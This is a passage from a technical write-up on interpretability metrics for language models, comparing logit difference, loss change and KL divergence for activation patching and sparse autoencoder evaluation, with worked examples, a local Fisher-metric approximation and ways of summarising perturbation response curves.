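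Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other metric for activation patching, which means replacing an activation with one saved from a different prompt. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whatever the other layers contribute. The effect of that addition on a probability depends on the starting probability. Raising one token's logit by 1 takes its probability from 0.10 to 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.99 to 0.996.

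The choice of metric can change the result of an experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and used a ratio to measure how strongly the effect of patching concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. Corrupting the prompt by swapping in another subject gave a ratio of 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. Corrupting it with random noise gave 1.74 and 0.77.

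Logit difference can mislead when the model starts out preferring the wrong answer, because any damage that flattens its predictions brings the two logits closer together and looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. A more basic problem for SAE features is that someone has to choose the two tokens. For a gender feature, "he" and "she" are natural choices, but most features on ordinary web text have no obvious pair.

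The loss needs no choice of tokens, because the text supplies one. If y is the token that actually came next, the loss is −log p(y), and the loss change is

log p(y) − log q(y)

A positive change in loss means the perturbation made the prediction worse, and a negative one means it made the prediction better. The metric does not measure how the model divides the remaining probability among tokens other than the correct one.

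KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it does not show whether the predictions got better or worse. The term log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the change in loss if token i comes next, so KL(p‖q) is the average change in loss over next tokens drawn from the model's own unperturbed predictions p.

The order of the distributions matters. Suppose that a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and that a push makes them equally likely. KL(p‖q), with the original distribution first, is 0.69. KL(q‖p) is 2.76, because it gives much more weight to the token that the original model considered nearly impossible. (All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat.)

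### How KL grows with a shift in the logits

Suppose a push changes the logits from z to z + αu, where the vector u gives the rise in each token's logit per unit of α. The new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(αuᵢ) / E_p[exp(αu)]

E_p denotes an average over tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the loss change if token i comes next:

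log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = log E_p[exp(αu)] − αuᵢ

Averaging this over p gives

KL(p‖q) = log E_p[exp(αu)] − αE_p[u]

For small α, the first term is approximately αE_p[u] + α²Var_p(u)/2, where Var_p(u) is the variance of the logit shifts, again weighted by p. The terms in α cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ α²Var_p(u)/2

Halving a small perturbation divides KL by about four. For large α, the token with the largest entry in u has nearly all the probability, and KL grows linearly with α, with slope max(u) − E_p[u].

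A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show both parts of the curve. Tokens A and B start with probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1), and the perturbation raises only B's logit, so the logits change in the direction u = (0, 1).

| α (also the change in logit difference) | Probability of B | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Loss change if A comes next | Loss change if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.010 | −0.090 |
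| 1 | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.073 | +0.159 | −0.841 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.294 | 0.408 | +0.494 | −1.506 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 2.26 | 1.96 | +2.756 | −2.244 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 6.70 | 2.30 | +7.698 | −2.302 |

At α = 1, the average loss change is 0.9 × 0.159 − 0.1 × 0.841 = 0.059, which equals KL(p‖q). As α increases from 0.1 to 1, the logit difference grows tenfold and KL grows about 127-fold. As α increases from 5 to 10, KL only triples.

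As α increases from 0 to 10, KL stays near zero at first and then climbs. It reaches 0.5, the level Heimersheim used in 2024 to compare directions, only at about α = 2.5. The curve has this shape even though the logits change at a constant rate throughout and nothing in this example suppresses small changes.

The same logit shift also produces different KL values depending on how confident the model was. If B starts at 0.5, raising its logit by 1 gives a KL of 0.120. If it starts at 0.01, the same shift gives 0.007, which is 17 times smaller. This complicates comparisons between base activations, because a confident prediction looks more robust in KL even if its logits move just as much. It does not bias comparisons between directions tested from the same base activation, because they share the same p.

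In their 2026 study of larger models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions produced up to about 70 times as much KL as the least responsive ones. If both KL values fall within the quadratic range, a 70-fold difference means the logit shifts differ in size by a factor of only about eight (√70 ≈ 8.4). In the linear range, the factor would be much closer to 70. A ratio of two KL values is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the curve they come from.

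### Loss change on real text

KL averages over tokens that the model expects, whereas the measured loss depends on tokens that people actually wrote. If r is the true distribution of the next token in some context, the average loss change is

Σᵢ rᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = KL(p‖q) + α(E_p[u] − E_r[u])

The last term is zero if the model's predictions match the text along the direction u. Otherwise it is linear in α and can have either sign. It outweighs KL, which is quadratic in α, when the push is small enough. In the two-token example, suppose B really comes next 20% of the time and the model gives it only 10%. At α = 1, KL is still 0.059, but the average loss falls by 0.041, so the push improved the model's predictions.

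Reversing a perturbation reverses the sign of the linear term in the change in loss. This affects Jack Lindsey's comparison of ablation with doubling at Anthropic, because he measured both by the average increase in loss. To a first approximation, ablating and doubling a feature shift the logits in opposite directions, so any linear term would raise the loss in one case and lower it in the other. This could explain some of the gap he found. Repeating the experiment with KL divergence, which has no linear term, would show how much.

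Loss is also a noisy way to measure a small effect. At α = 0.1 in the two-token example, the loss changes by +0.010 or −0.090 depending on the next token, while the average change is only 0.0005. If the next tokens followed the model's own predictions, an experimenter would need about 17,000 of them for the average to be two standard errors above zero. KL gives the same average from a single forward pass because it uses the whole predicted distribution rather than sampled tokens. This is a strong practical reason to prefer KL for small pushes along single features.

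### A step-like curve at the last layer

Giglemiani and colleagues found that the KL response curve in GPT-2 small looked like a step even when they perturbed the activation just before the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final activation into logits. No later layers remain to suppress small changes at that point, so error correction cannot explain the initial plateau. They suggested that the logarithm in KL makes the start of the curve look flatter by amplifying large differences, and they mentioned the softmax as another possible cause. They used L2 distance at a late layer as their main metric because KL plots tended to obscure the structure of the plateaus.

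They were right to distrust the flat start, but the algebra above suggests that the logarithm does not cause it. The loss change for a single token, log(pᵢ/qᵢ), also contains the logarithm, yet it starts out linear, with slope E_p[u] − uᵢ. The slope disappears only when KL averages over tokens with weights p, because the positive and negative slopes cancel exactly. Any smooth measure that is zero for no change and positive for every other change must start with a slope of zero. For example, the sum of squared differences between the probabilities, which has no logarithm, also starts flat.

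Taking the square root of KL removes this effect, since the square root grows roughly linearly at first when KL starts out quadratic. In the two-token example, √(2·KL) is 0.030 at α = 0.1 and 0.34 at α = 1, so it grows nearly in proportion to α. A plateau that remains after taking the square root needs another explanation.

A step also has to level off at the top, but the derivation does not predict this for KL(p‖q), whose slope never decreases when the logits move at a constant rate. Two other things could flatten the top, but Giglemiani and colleagues discuss neither.

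One is the final layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before the unembedding. Take a push at right angles to the final activation h, and ignore the subtraction of the mean and any constant terms. A step of length α then turns the activation by an angle θ with tan θ = α/‖h‖, and normalisation removes the change in length. The logits become

cos θ · z + sin θ · z_d

where z is the original vector of logits and z_d is what the model would produce for an activation pointing entirely along the push. However large α becomes, the logits only approach z_d. Suppose the original prediction is again 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and z_d puts B ahead of A by 5. KL is 0.10 for a step of a quarter of the activation's norm, 0.49 for half the norm, 1.59 for the full norm and 2.85 for twice the norm. It can never exceed 4.18. This gives a curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off, with no error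 correction anywhere.

The levelling off happens only when the steps are long. If the final norm in GPT-2 small is about 610, as estimated earlier, a step of 50 is only 8% of it and would be too short to show the effect.

The other possible cause is the order of the distributions. In the table, KL(q‖p) rises from 0.07 to 1.96 between α = 1 and α = 5, then barely changes. It cannot exceed log(1/0.1) = 2.30, because B's original probability was 0.1. KL in this order therefore produces a complete step even when the logits change at a constant rate with no intervening normalisation.

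Giglemiani and colleagues do not state the order of the arguments in their KL divergence or the length of their last-layer pushes, so the cause of the upper part of the step is still unclear. They may also have used "step-function-like" loosely, for a curve that stays flat and then rises. Testing a version of GPT-2 without layer normalisation would help to identify the cause. Shinkle and Heimersheim used such a model in 2025 and still found plateaus after early-layer pushes, so normalisation is not necessary for plateaus in general. Pushing the last activation of that model should give a curve for KL(p‖q) that starts flat and then rises without levelling off.

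KL starts with a slope of zero from both real activations and random vectors, so its flat start doesn't undermine the finding that plateaus are wider around real activations. The starting predictions may differ in confidence, which could produce part of the difference in plateau width measured with KL. But the difference also appears in late-layer L2 distance, which does not depend on the model's confidence.

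Giglemiani and colleagues also repeated their comparison of perturbation targets with KL divergence, again perturbing the early layer. For all four main kinds of target, in both absolute and relative units, the curve was steepest four to seven steps (out of 100) later than with L2 distance. For real targets in relative units, for example, the average steepest point moved from step 51.7 to step 56.3. The order of the target types did not change.

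They took the later jump as a sign that the model's output distribution is more robust to noise than its last-layer activations, but the metric alone could produce the delay. If KL is roughly the square of an L2 curve, its slope is proportional to the L2 distance times the L2 slope, and that product peaks after the L2 slope because the distance is still growing. They also describe the KL jumps as more localised than the L2 jumps in relative units, but their table shows the opposite. The standard deviation for real targets is 9.1 steps with KL and 7.4 with L2, and it is also larger with KL for the other three kinds of target.

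### Loss recovered and its denominator

Studies that replace a whole activation with its SAE reconstruction often convert the loss change into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests, define it as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. An SAE scores 1 if its reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as the zeros do.

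Zero ablation usually does so much damage that an SAE can get a high score without being faithful. Suppose that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the loss from 2 to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 13. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or about 91%, even though the reconstruction makes the model give the right token only about 37% as much probability as before (e⁻¹, as a geometric average). A model that gave equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so zero ablation in this example is worse than guessing at random from that vocabulary.

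In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), an SAE on GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zero ablation gave a loss above 10. The team reported a loss recovered score of around 97.5% for its SAEs, but said it did not think this one was of particularly high quality, partly because most of its features never activated.

The score also depends on which part of the model the SAE reconstructs. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far for that token, while zeroing the output of one MLP block leaves the rest of the stream intact. Suppose two SAEs damage the model's predictions equally, each raising the loss from 2 to 2.1. The first reconstructs the residual stream, and zeroing the stream gives a loss of 13, so this SAE scores 99%. The second reconstructs an MLP output, and zeroing that output gives a loss of 2.5,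 so this SAE scores 80%.

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) instead divides the loss increase by the original loss and subtracts the result from 1. It warns readers not to compare its scores with loss recovered. With this formula, a rise in loss from 2 to 3 scores 50% instead of 91%, and the Google DeepMind example scores about 94%.

The plain loss increase avoids the problem of the denominator. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports the difference in loss directly, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses the increase in loss to judge how much harm different parts of the SAE's error do. But an increase of 0.5 represents a bigger loss of ability in a strong model than in a weak one. Some researchers therefore prefer to estimate how much less training compute would produce a model with the same loss. By one such estimate, inserting OpenAI's 16-million-feature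 SAE into GPT-4 left the model performing like one trained with about a tenth of the compute, a drop that can occur even when the percentage of loss recovered is in the high nineties.

KL scores can have the same weakness. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives SAEBench's KL score as

1 − KL(original‖SAE) / KL(original‖zero-ablated)

Here too, dividing by the damage from zero ablation makes most SAEs look good. The score also depends on the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. In the two-token example, if α = 1 stands for the SAE's error and α = 10 for zero ablation, the score is 99.1% with the original distribution first and 96.8% with it second. That gap could easily be larger than the difference between two competing SAEs.

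### Should an SAE preserve every probability?

Readers of Wes Gurnee's 2024 post on SAE reconstruction errors debated in the comments whether KL or loss was the better test. Gurnee preferred KL because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probability of every token, while the loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token.

A simple example shows what he was worried about. A model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the correct token keeps its probability, but the two wrong tokens swap theirs. The loss doesn't change, so loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.42 and the model's second choice is a different token.

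A commenter replied that SAEs may not need to be that faithful, because some of the differences between the two distributions may be noise that nobody wants to explain. If the reconstruction makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably lost something useful, but a change in the relative probabilities of wrong tokens is harder to interpret. On this view, looking only at the loss filters out changes that do not matter. The commenter was torn, though, because researchers may also want to explain a model's confident errors, and an SAE that changes those errors would mislead them.

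Gurnee answered that KL already does some filtering, since it is mostly unaffected by changes to tokens that had low probability under the original model. This is true when an unlikely token becomes even less likely. If a token's probability halves from 0.001, that token adds only 0.0007 to KL. But KL can be large when an unlikely token gains a lot of probability, because other tokens must lose that probability. In the earlier example, the push raised a token from 0.001 to 0.5 and KL was 0.69. This seems right for a test of faithfulness, because a large rise in the probability of a strange word is a change that matters.

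Gurnee is right if the purpose of the SAE is to explain the model, because an explanation of a model should cover its mistakes. The commenter's filter also removes less than it seems to. If a model's predictions match the text, the average loss change equals KL. This includes the effect of shifting probability among wrong tokens, because each of those tokens is sometimes the right answer in another context. Loss gives separate information only where the model's predictions differ from the text. If an SAE's average KL is 0.2 and its average loss increase is 0.1, some of what it changed was probably model error. Researchers need to report both numbers to detect this.

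Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small led to the same main conclusion with both metrics. He agreed with the commenter that one needs a good baseline to tell how much change counts as noise.

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use different metrics. Karvonen and colleagues use loss recovered as the main measure of reconstruction in SAEBench and KL as an additional one. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) also use loss recovered, but not KL. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses both. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports average KL instead of loss recovered, along with the drop in how often the model's top prediction is correct.

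*C²R* (2026) reports that most of the SAEs it tested "maintain full recovery" of the loss, and explains that a score of 1 or more means the model's loss is no higher with the SAE than without it. An SAE with such a score may still change many predictions, because improvements on some tokens can cancel damage on others. The KL score has a maximum of 1, which it reaches only if the SAE leaves every prediction unchanged.

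These scores can at least detect small differences between SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and tested which of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants. Only seven did so with confidence, including SAEBench's four core reconstruction metrics. Most of the others varied more between training runs of the same variant, or between snapshots of one run, than between variants.

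But a metric can separate SAEs reliably without measuring whether their features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stayed close to their random starting values. On both loss and KL, these versions closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. Karvonen and colleagues similarly point out that an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. Switching from loss to KL does not fix this, because both metrics measure the reconstruction as a whole.

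Perturbing one feature at a time avoids that limitation, and the choice of metric then depends more on the question. Ablating a feature and measuring the loss shows whether the feature was helping the model predict this text. KL is better for testing whether the model responds to the feature at all, because a perturbation that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave the average loss unchanged. If the feature has a known function, such as distinguishing "he" from "she", the logit difference measures that function directly and grows in proportion to small shifts that produce almost no change in KL.

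## How far to push, and how to summarise the response curve

The length of the push can matter as much as the metric. One direction may have the larger effect at a step of 10 and the smaller effect at a step of 80. Recording the whole response curve shows this, but thousands of curves are too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. The choice of summary statistic can also change which direction looks more important.

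### Small, ordinary and very large steps

Very small steps measure how strongly the output responds at the base activation. L2 distance at a late layer grows roughly linearly at first, so its local sensitivity is the slope of the response curve at zero. KL divergence starts with a slope of zero, so its local sensitivity is the curvature there, which determines how fast the quadratic part grows.

Steps as large as a feature's normal activation, usually made by ablating the feature, measure how much the model relies on it at its actual strength in text. The lengths of these steps vary a lot, even on a single token. Giglemiani and colleagues counted about 21 active features per activation in GPT-2 small, among activations that their SAE reconstructed well. The strongest feature accounted for around 49% of the total feature activity, and the next for only about 10%, so ablating the strongest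 is a step about five times as long as ablating the second strongest. If the model were equally sensitive to both directions and KL grew quadratically, ablating the strongest would produce about 24 times as much KL.

Very large steps move the activation to values that no real text would produce. They are useful for measuring how far a model can be steered before its output becomes incoherent, but they are a poor guide to what a feature does in ordinary use.

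The GPT-2 small data give a rough idea of how large a perturbation can be before it stops being small. On the way from one real activation towards another about 40 away, the slope of the L2 curve had changed by more than 10% after an average distance of 12, and the curve was steepest at about 21. Measured as a fraction of the path, the nearly linear part covered the first 30%.

Distance alone does not show when an activation has left the normal range. Two real activations just before layer 6 of GPT-2 small are about 82 apart on average. But if a feature's activity never exceeds 40 in real text, a push of 50 along that feature takes the activation outside the normal range, even though 50 is less than that average distance.

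### A formula for small steps

For very small steps, an experimenter can predict the KL divergence without running the perturbed model at all. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, uses the formula

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the perturbation, written as a vector. For a push of length α along a unit direction d, it is αd.
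- J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of the final activation for a tiny change in each coordinate of the perturbed activation. It covers all the layers in between.
- H is the Fisher information matrix of the next-token distribution. It measures how fast the distribution changes as the final activation moves.
- G is the pullback Fisher metric, so called because J carries H back from the final activation to the layer of the push.

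H has a simple form. The unembedding holds one vector wₐ for each token a, and the token's logit is the dot product of wₐ with the final activation, plus a constant in some models. H is the covariance matrix of these vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities:

H = Σₐ pₐ(wₐ − w̄)(wₐ − w̄)ᵀ

where w̄ is the weighted average of the vectors. Moving the final activation in some direction has a large effect if it separates the logits of tokens that the model considers likely.

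For a push along d, the formula becomes ½α²dᵀGd. Here dᵀGd equals Var_p(u), the variance of the logit shifts used earlier to show that KL starts out quadratic. The Jacobian now gives those shifts for a push at any layer. An experimenter needs only one directional derivative, Jd. Multiplying Jd by the unembedding gives u, and the variance can be computed from u and p without building G, which would have about a million entries in a model with 1,024 dimensions.

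Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models came from six families and had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He perturbed each one at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. The median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Calculus guarantees that the formula holds for small enough steps in any smooth network, so this agreement mostly confirms that the computation is correct and the steps were short enough. The more useful result is that even with steps chosen to be small, the measured KL was in one case 22% higher than predicted.

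The formula also helps explain why isotropic random directions are such a weak baseline. Their average curvature is the average over all directions in activation space, most of which have little curvature. In six models that Picozzi examined on natural text, the five most sensitive directions of H accounted for 55% of the total curvature at the final activation. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, each of those five would have on average about 113 times the mean curvature. A feature direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to one of them would get about 4.5 times the mean from that overlap alone, which is enough to beat the average isotropic direction at small steps.

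Steps can also be too small. Halving the step divides the KL by four, and in 32-bit arithmetic, which has about seven significant digits, a KL of one ten-millionth may be mostly rounding error. Lower precision makes this worse. Picozzi computed some steering directions by inverting a version of G, first in 32-bit and then in 16-bit arithmetic. The cosine similarity between the two results had an absolute value between 0.06 and 0.54, so rounding had greatly changed the directions.

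A simple check of the quadratic formula is to double the step and see whether KL quadruples. In the two-token example from the discussion of KL, doubling the step from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies KL by 4.1, so the formula works well there. Doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies KL by 5.0, and doubling it from 5 to 10 multiplies KL by only 3.0.

### Predicting the effect of ablations

SAE features are a harder test of the formula because the feature's activity determines the length of each ablation. Picozzi used an SAE that keeps the 32 strongest features on each token, at layer 12 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. He chose 71 features on one set of 18 contexts and tested them on another 18. Of those features, 57 were active in the test contexts, which gave 303 ablations.

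Before each ablation he computed ½δᵀGδ, where δ is the change the ablation would make to the activation. Across the 303 ablations, this prediction had a Spearman correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.) Ranking the ablations by the feature's activation magnitude gave 0.896. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.069 to 0.136.

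For a feature with activity f, the predicted KL is ½f²dᵀGd. If the model were equally sensitive to every feature in every context, ranking by activity would be perfect. Activity alone already scores 0.896, compared with 0.997 for the predicted KL, so much of the order among these ablations reflects step length. G adds the part that depends on direction and context. A comparison at equal step length would test that part on its own, and would probably separate the two predictors more.

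A rank correlation also doesn't show that the predicted sizes were right. If every measured KL were double its prediction, the correlation would still be 1. The result does support using the local formula to decide which ablations to run, at least in this model. The evidence comes from one layer and one SAE, and the 303 ablations involve only 57 distinct features.

An experimenter may want to know a feature's effect on particular tokens rather than its total effect. Picozzi also used the first set of contexts to choose tokens whose probabilities should change, and the expected sign of each change. He then tested two scores for predicting the effect on these tokens. The first, attribution patching, multiplies a feature's activity by the gradient of a chosen objective to estimate how much ablation will change that objective. The second divides the square of that estimate by δᵀGδ.

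| Outcome of the ablation | Better predictor | Rank correlation | Alternative | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | ½δᵀGδ | 0.997 | Activation magnitude | 0.896 |
| Share of all probability change that falls on the chosen tokens | Ratio | 0.935 | Attribution patching | 0.506 |
| Changes have the expected signs | Ratio | 0.746 | Attribution patching | 0.354 |
| Absolute size of the effect on the objective | Attribution patching | 0.987 | Ratio | 0.525 |

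The split makes sense because the ratio does not depend on the length of the push. Doubling δ multiplies both its numerator and its denominator by four. The ratio therefore measures how selective a feature is, while attribution patching estimates the size of its effect. Suppose ablating one feature shifts the objective by 1 with a KL of 1, and ablating another shifts it by 0.2 with a KL of 0.02. Since δᵀGδ is twice the predicted KL, the ratios are 0.5 and 1. The second feature has a smaller effect, but a larger share of that effect is on the objective. An experimenter looking for a feature to steer with might prefer the second, while one asking what drives a prediction would start with the first.

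### Where the local formula fails

The quadratic formula has no way to distinguish a push along d from a push along −d, because squaring removes the sign. It therefore predicts the same KL for ablating a feature and for doubling it. The next term in the expansion does depend on the sign. In the notation used so far, Picozzi's version of it is

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½α²Var_p(u) + (α³/6)[M₃(u) + 3Cov_p(u, u′)]

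M₃(u) is the third central moment of the logit shifts, which measures how lopsided they are when weighted by p. The vector u′ is the rate at which the shifts change as the push gets longer, and Cov_p is a covariance weighted by p. The M₃ term comes from the softmax, and the covariance term comes from the layers above the push. The covariance would be zero if the logits moved at a constant rate.

In the two-token example, the logits move at a constant rate, so only M₃ matters. At α = 2, the quadratic term gives a KL of 0.18, adding the cubic term gives 0.28, and the true value is 0.29. At α = 5, the quadratic term gives about half the true value.

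In a real network, the layers above the push seem to matter more. Picozzi checked the cubic correction in Pythia-410M on four prompts, with pushes at layers 4, 12 and 20 and at the final activation. The average error was 0.345 with M₃ alone and 0.0176 with the covariance term added. The local formula therefore starts to fail at internal layers mainly because the network's response to the direction changes as the push grows. Averaging the KL from a push along d and an equal push along −d cancels the cubic term, so the average estimates curvature better than either push alone.

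The prediction errors grow with the size of the push. In another experiment, Picozzi used G to predict how much less unwanted change one method of choosing a steering direction would cause than another. Averaged over 11 models, the measured advantage was 92% of the prediction at the smallest of three intervention sizes, 86% at the middle one and 76% at the largest. He also tried to predict this loss of accuracy from M₃. The rank correlation was 0.49 to 0.75 for moderate pushes in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but the association changed sign for larger pushes.

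Recomputing G after every short step keeps the formula accurate, and Picozzi did this for some steering experiments. But the KLs of the short steps don't add up to the KL between the start and the end. If ten equal steps keep shifting the logits at about the same rate, and each has a KL of 0.001, the sum is 0.01, but the KL from start to end is about 0.1 because KL grows with the square of the total shift. An experimenter who compares a summed KL with a start-to-end KL could be wrong by a factor equal to the number of steps.

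### Response curves that cross

Two response curves that differ only in scale never cross. If one direction always needs half the push that another needs for the same effect, it has a larger effect at every perturbation length. If the curves do cross, they have different shapes, and which direction matters more depends on the length chosen.

Lee and Heimersheim found an apparent case of this when they pushed activations along SAE error directions, which run from the base activation towards the SAE's reconstruction of it. They scaled each direction to length 1 and moved up to 101 units along it, well past the average distance between two real activations at that layer.

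One study compared ordinary SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations, with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. End-to-end training minimises the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction in place. One variant is also trained to match the activations at later layers.

For ordinary SAEs, a lower L0 went with a larger effect. For end-to-end SAEs, Lee and Heimersheim report that the order by L0 reversed between short and long lengths, but they describe lower L0 as giving the larger KL both below a length of 50, except at L0s of 21.0 and 27.5, and above 70. If the order does reverse, their statement about one of these two ranges must be a mistake.

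The statement about short lengths is probably the correct one. Preserving the output is harder with fewer features, so the error of an SAE with lower L0 should change the output more at the distances where its reconstructions lie. If so, the SAEs with higher L0 have the larger effect above 70. But this is a guess based on how the SAEs were trained, and the opposite could be true.

The shape of the curves gives a plausible reason for a reversal. Along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs, KL stayed low and then rose sharply from a length of around 50. Training had pushed KL down at one point on each of these lines, the reconstruction, which for these SAEs tends to lie far from the original activation. It did nothing to keep KL low beyond that point. In a longer forum write-up of the same study, Daniel (2024) suspects that the training objective caused the reversal. As support, he points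 out that the reversal disappears for the basic end-to-end SAEs when he measures L2 distance after the last layer instead of KL.

If the reversal is real, an experimenter who tested these SAEs at length 40 and another who tested them at length 80 would rank them in opposite orders, though neither had made a mistake. Neither ranking would describe the directions in general. An error direction at least has a natural length to report, the distance from the activation to its reconstruction, because that is the size of the SAE's actual error. Pushing further tests a larger error than the SAE made.

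### Five ways to reduce a curve to one number

Write f(α) for the measured effect at a step of length α. The studies of GPT-2 small used five summaries of this curve.

| Summary | How to compute it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at a fixed step | Read f(α) at a chosen α | The order may differ at another α |
| Threshold step | Find the first α where f(α) reaches a set level, such as a KL of 0.5 or an L2 distance of 20 | Some curves never reach the level |
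| Steepest step | Find the α where f rises fastest | Noise can create a false peak, and a straight curve has none |
| Area-based step | Find the α that maximises ½αf(α) divided by the area under the curve up to α | Curves that slow down from the start peak near zero |
| Departure from linearity | Find the first α where the slope differs from its initial value by more than 10% of that value | A steeper start can delay it |

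The area-based step uses the ratio of a triangle's area to the area under the curve up to α. The triangle has corners at the origin, at α on the horizontal axis, and at the point on the curve above α. If the curve is a straight line from the origin, the two areas are equal and the ratio is 1 everywhere. If the curve stays low and then jumps, the triangle suddenly becomes much larger than the area under the curve, so the ratio peaks around the jump.

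Giglemiani and colleagues used the ratio partly as a sanity check. They expected most curves to speed up as the perturbation grew, and an early peak identifies the ones that slowed down instead. But if a curve grows exactly as α², the ratio is 1.5 at every length and has no peak. Any peak found in the quadratic part of a KL curve would therefore be mostly noise.

Summarising the curve by the location of its steepest step causes a related problem with KL. When the logits move at a constant rate, the slope of KL(p‖q) never decreases, so the steepest step is at the far end of whatever range the experimenter chose. Its location then depends only on that range, not on the model.

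### Why a local measure can't predict a threshold

Suppose the response to one direction rises steadily, f(α) = 0.4α. Two other directions start out with only a quarter of that slope but have a sudden jump of 40 later on:

f(α) = 0.1α + 40/(1 + e^(c − α))

The jump is centred at c, which is 30 for one of these directions and 80 for the other. The table gives the five summaries, with the slope at zero for comparison.

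| Summary | Steady rise | Jump at 30 | Jump at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at zero | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect at a step of 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect at a step of 40 | 16 | 44 | 4 |
| Effect at a step of 90 | 36 | 49 | 49 |
| Step where the effect reaches 20 | 50 | 30 | 79 |
| Steepest step | None | 30 | 80 |
| Area-based step | None | 31 | 82 |
| Departure from linearity | Never | 22 | 72 |

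The steady direction is four times as sensitive as the other two when measured by slope, but ranks between them when measured by threshold. The two curves with jumps are practically identical near zero, where a jump at 30 changes the slope by less than one part in a billion, so no local measurement could show which will cross the threshold at 30 and which at 79.

A transformer can easily produce curves like these. A neuron that is switched off at the base activation contributes almost nothing to the Jacobian, so G contains almost no information about what happens once the push switches it on. G also contains almost no information about what happens when an attention head starts attending to a different token halfway through a push.

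A local measure predicts thresholds if the curves differ only in scale. For a purely quadratic KL curve, the step at which KL reaches 0.5 is exactly 1/√(dᵀGd). In the two-token example, that formula gives 3.3 and the true value is 2.5, a moderate error. If the curve had contained a jump, the prediction could have been wrong by any amount.

This limits the use of G in the debate on error correction. The theory described at the beginning predicts that plateaus end sooner along true features than along random directions. If the network suppresses small changes in every direction, the local response may be tiny in all of them, and the predicted difference appears only where the plateaus end. Comparing dᵀGd between features and random directions would then give only weak evidence for or against the theory, whatever the result.

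### The same perturbations under three summaries

Giglemiani and colleagues applied three of the summaries to the perturbations towards real, random and synthetic targets described earlier. The table shows their results for absolute steps of length 0.5. A lower KS statistic again means results closer to those for real targets.

| Summary | Mean step: real | Random | Synthetic-baseline | Synthetic-structured | KS: random | Synthetic-baseline | Synthetic-structured |
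|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest step | 41.2 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 43.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Area-based step | 41.9 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Departure from linearity | 24.2 | 29.8 | 32.9 | 26.7 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Synthetic-baseline activations are closer to real ones than random points are when measured by the steepest step (0.31 against 0.44) or the area-based step, but further away when measured by departure from linearity (0.40 against 0.22). The same disagreement appears when step size is expressed as a fraction of the path. The baseline activations are again closer by steepest step (0.27 against 0.62) and further away by departure from linearity (0.37 against 0.27).

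Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 1,000 perturbations of each kind, two samples from the same distribution would give a KS statistic above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. As a control, the researchers also pushed activations towards the SAE's reconstructions of real targets. With absolute steps, the steepest-step statistic for these was only 0.02, so reconstruction error does not explain why the synthetic activations look different.

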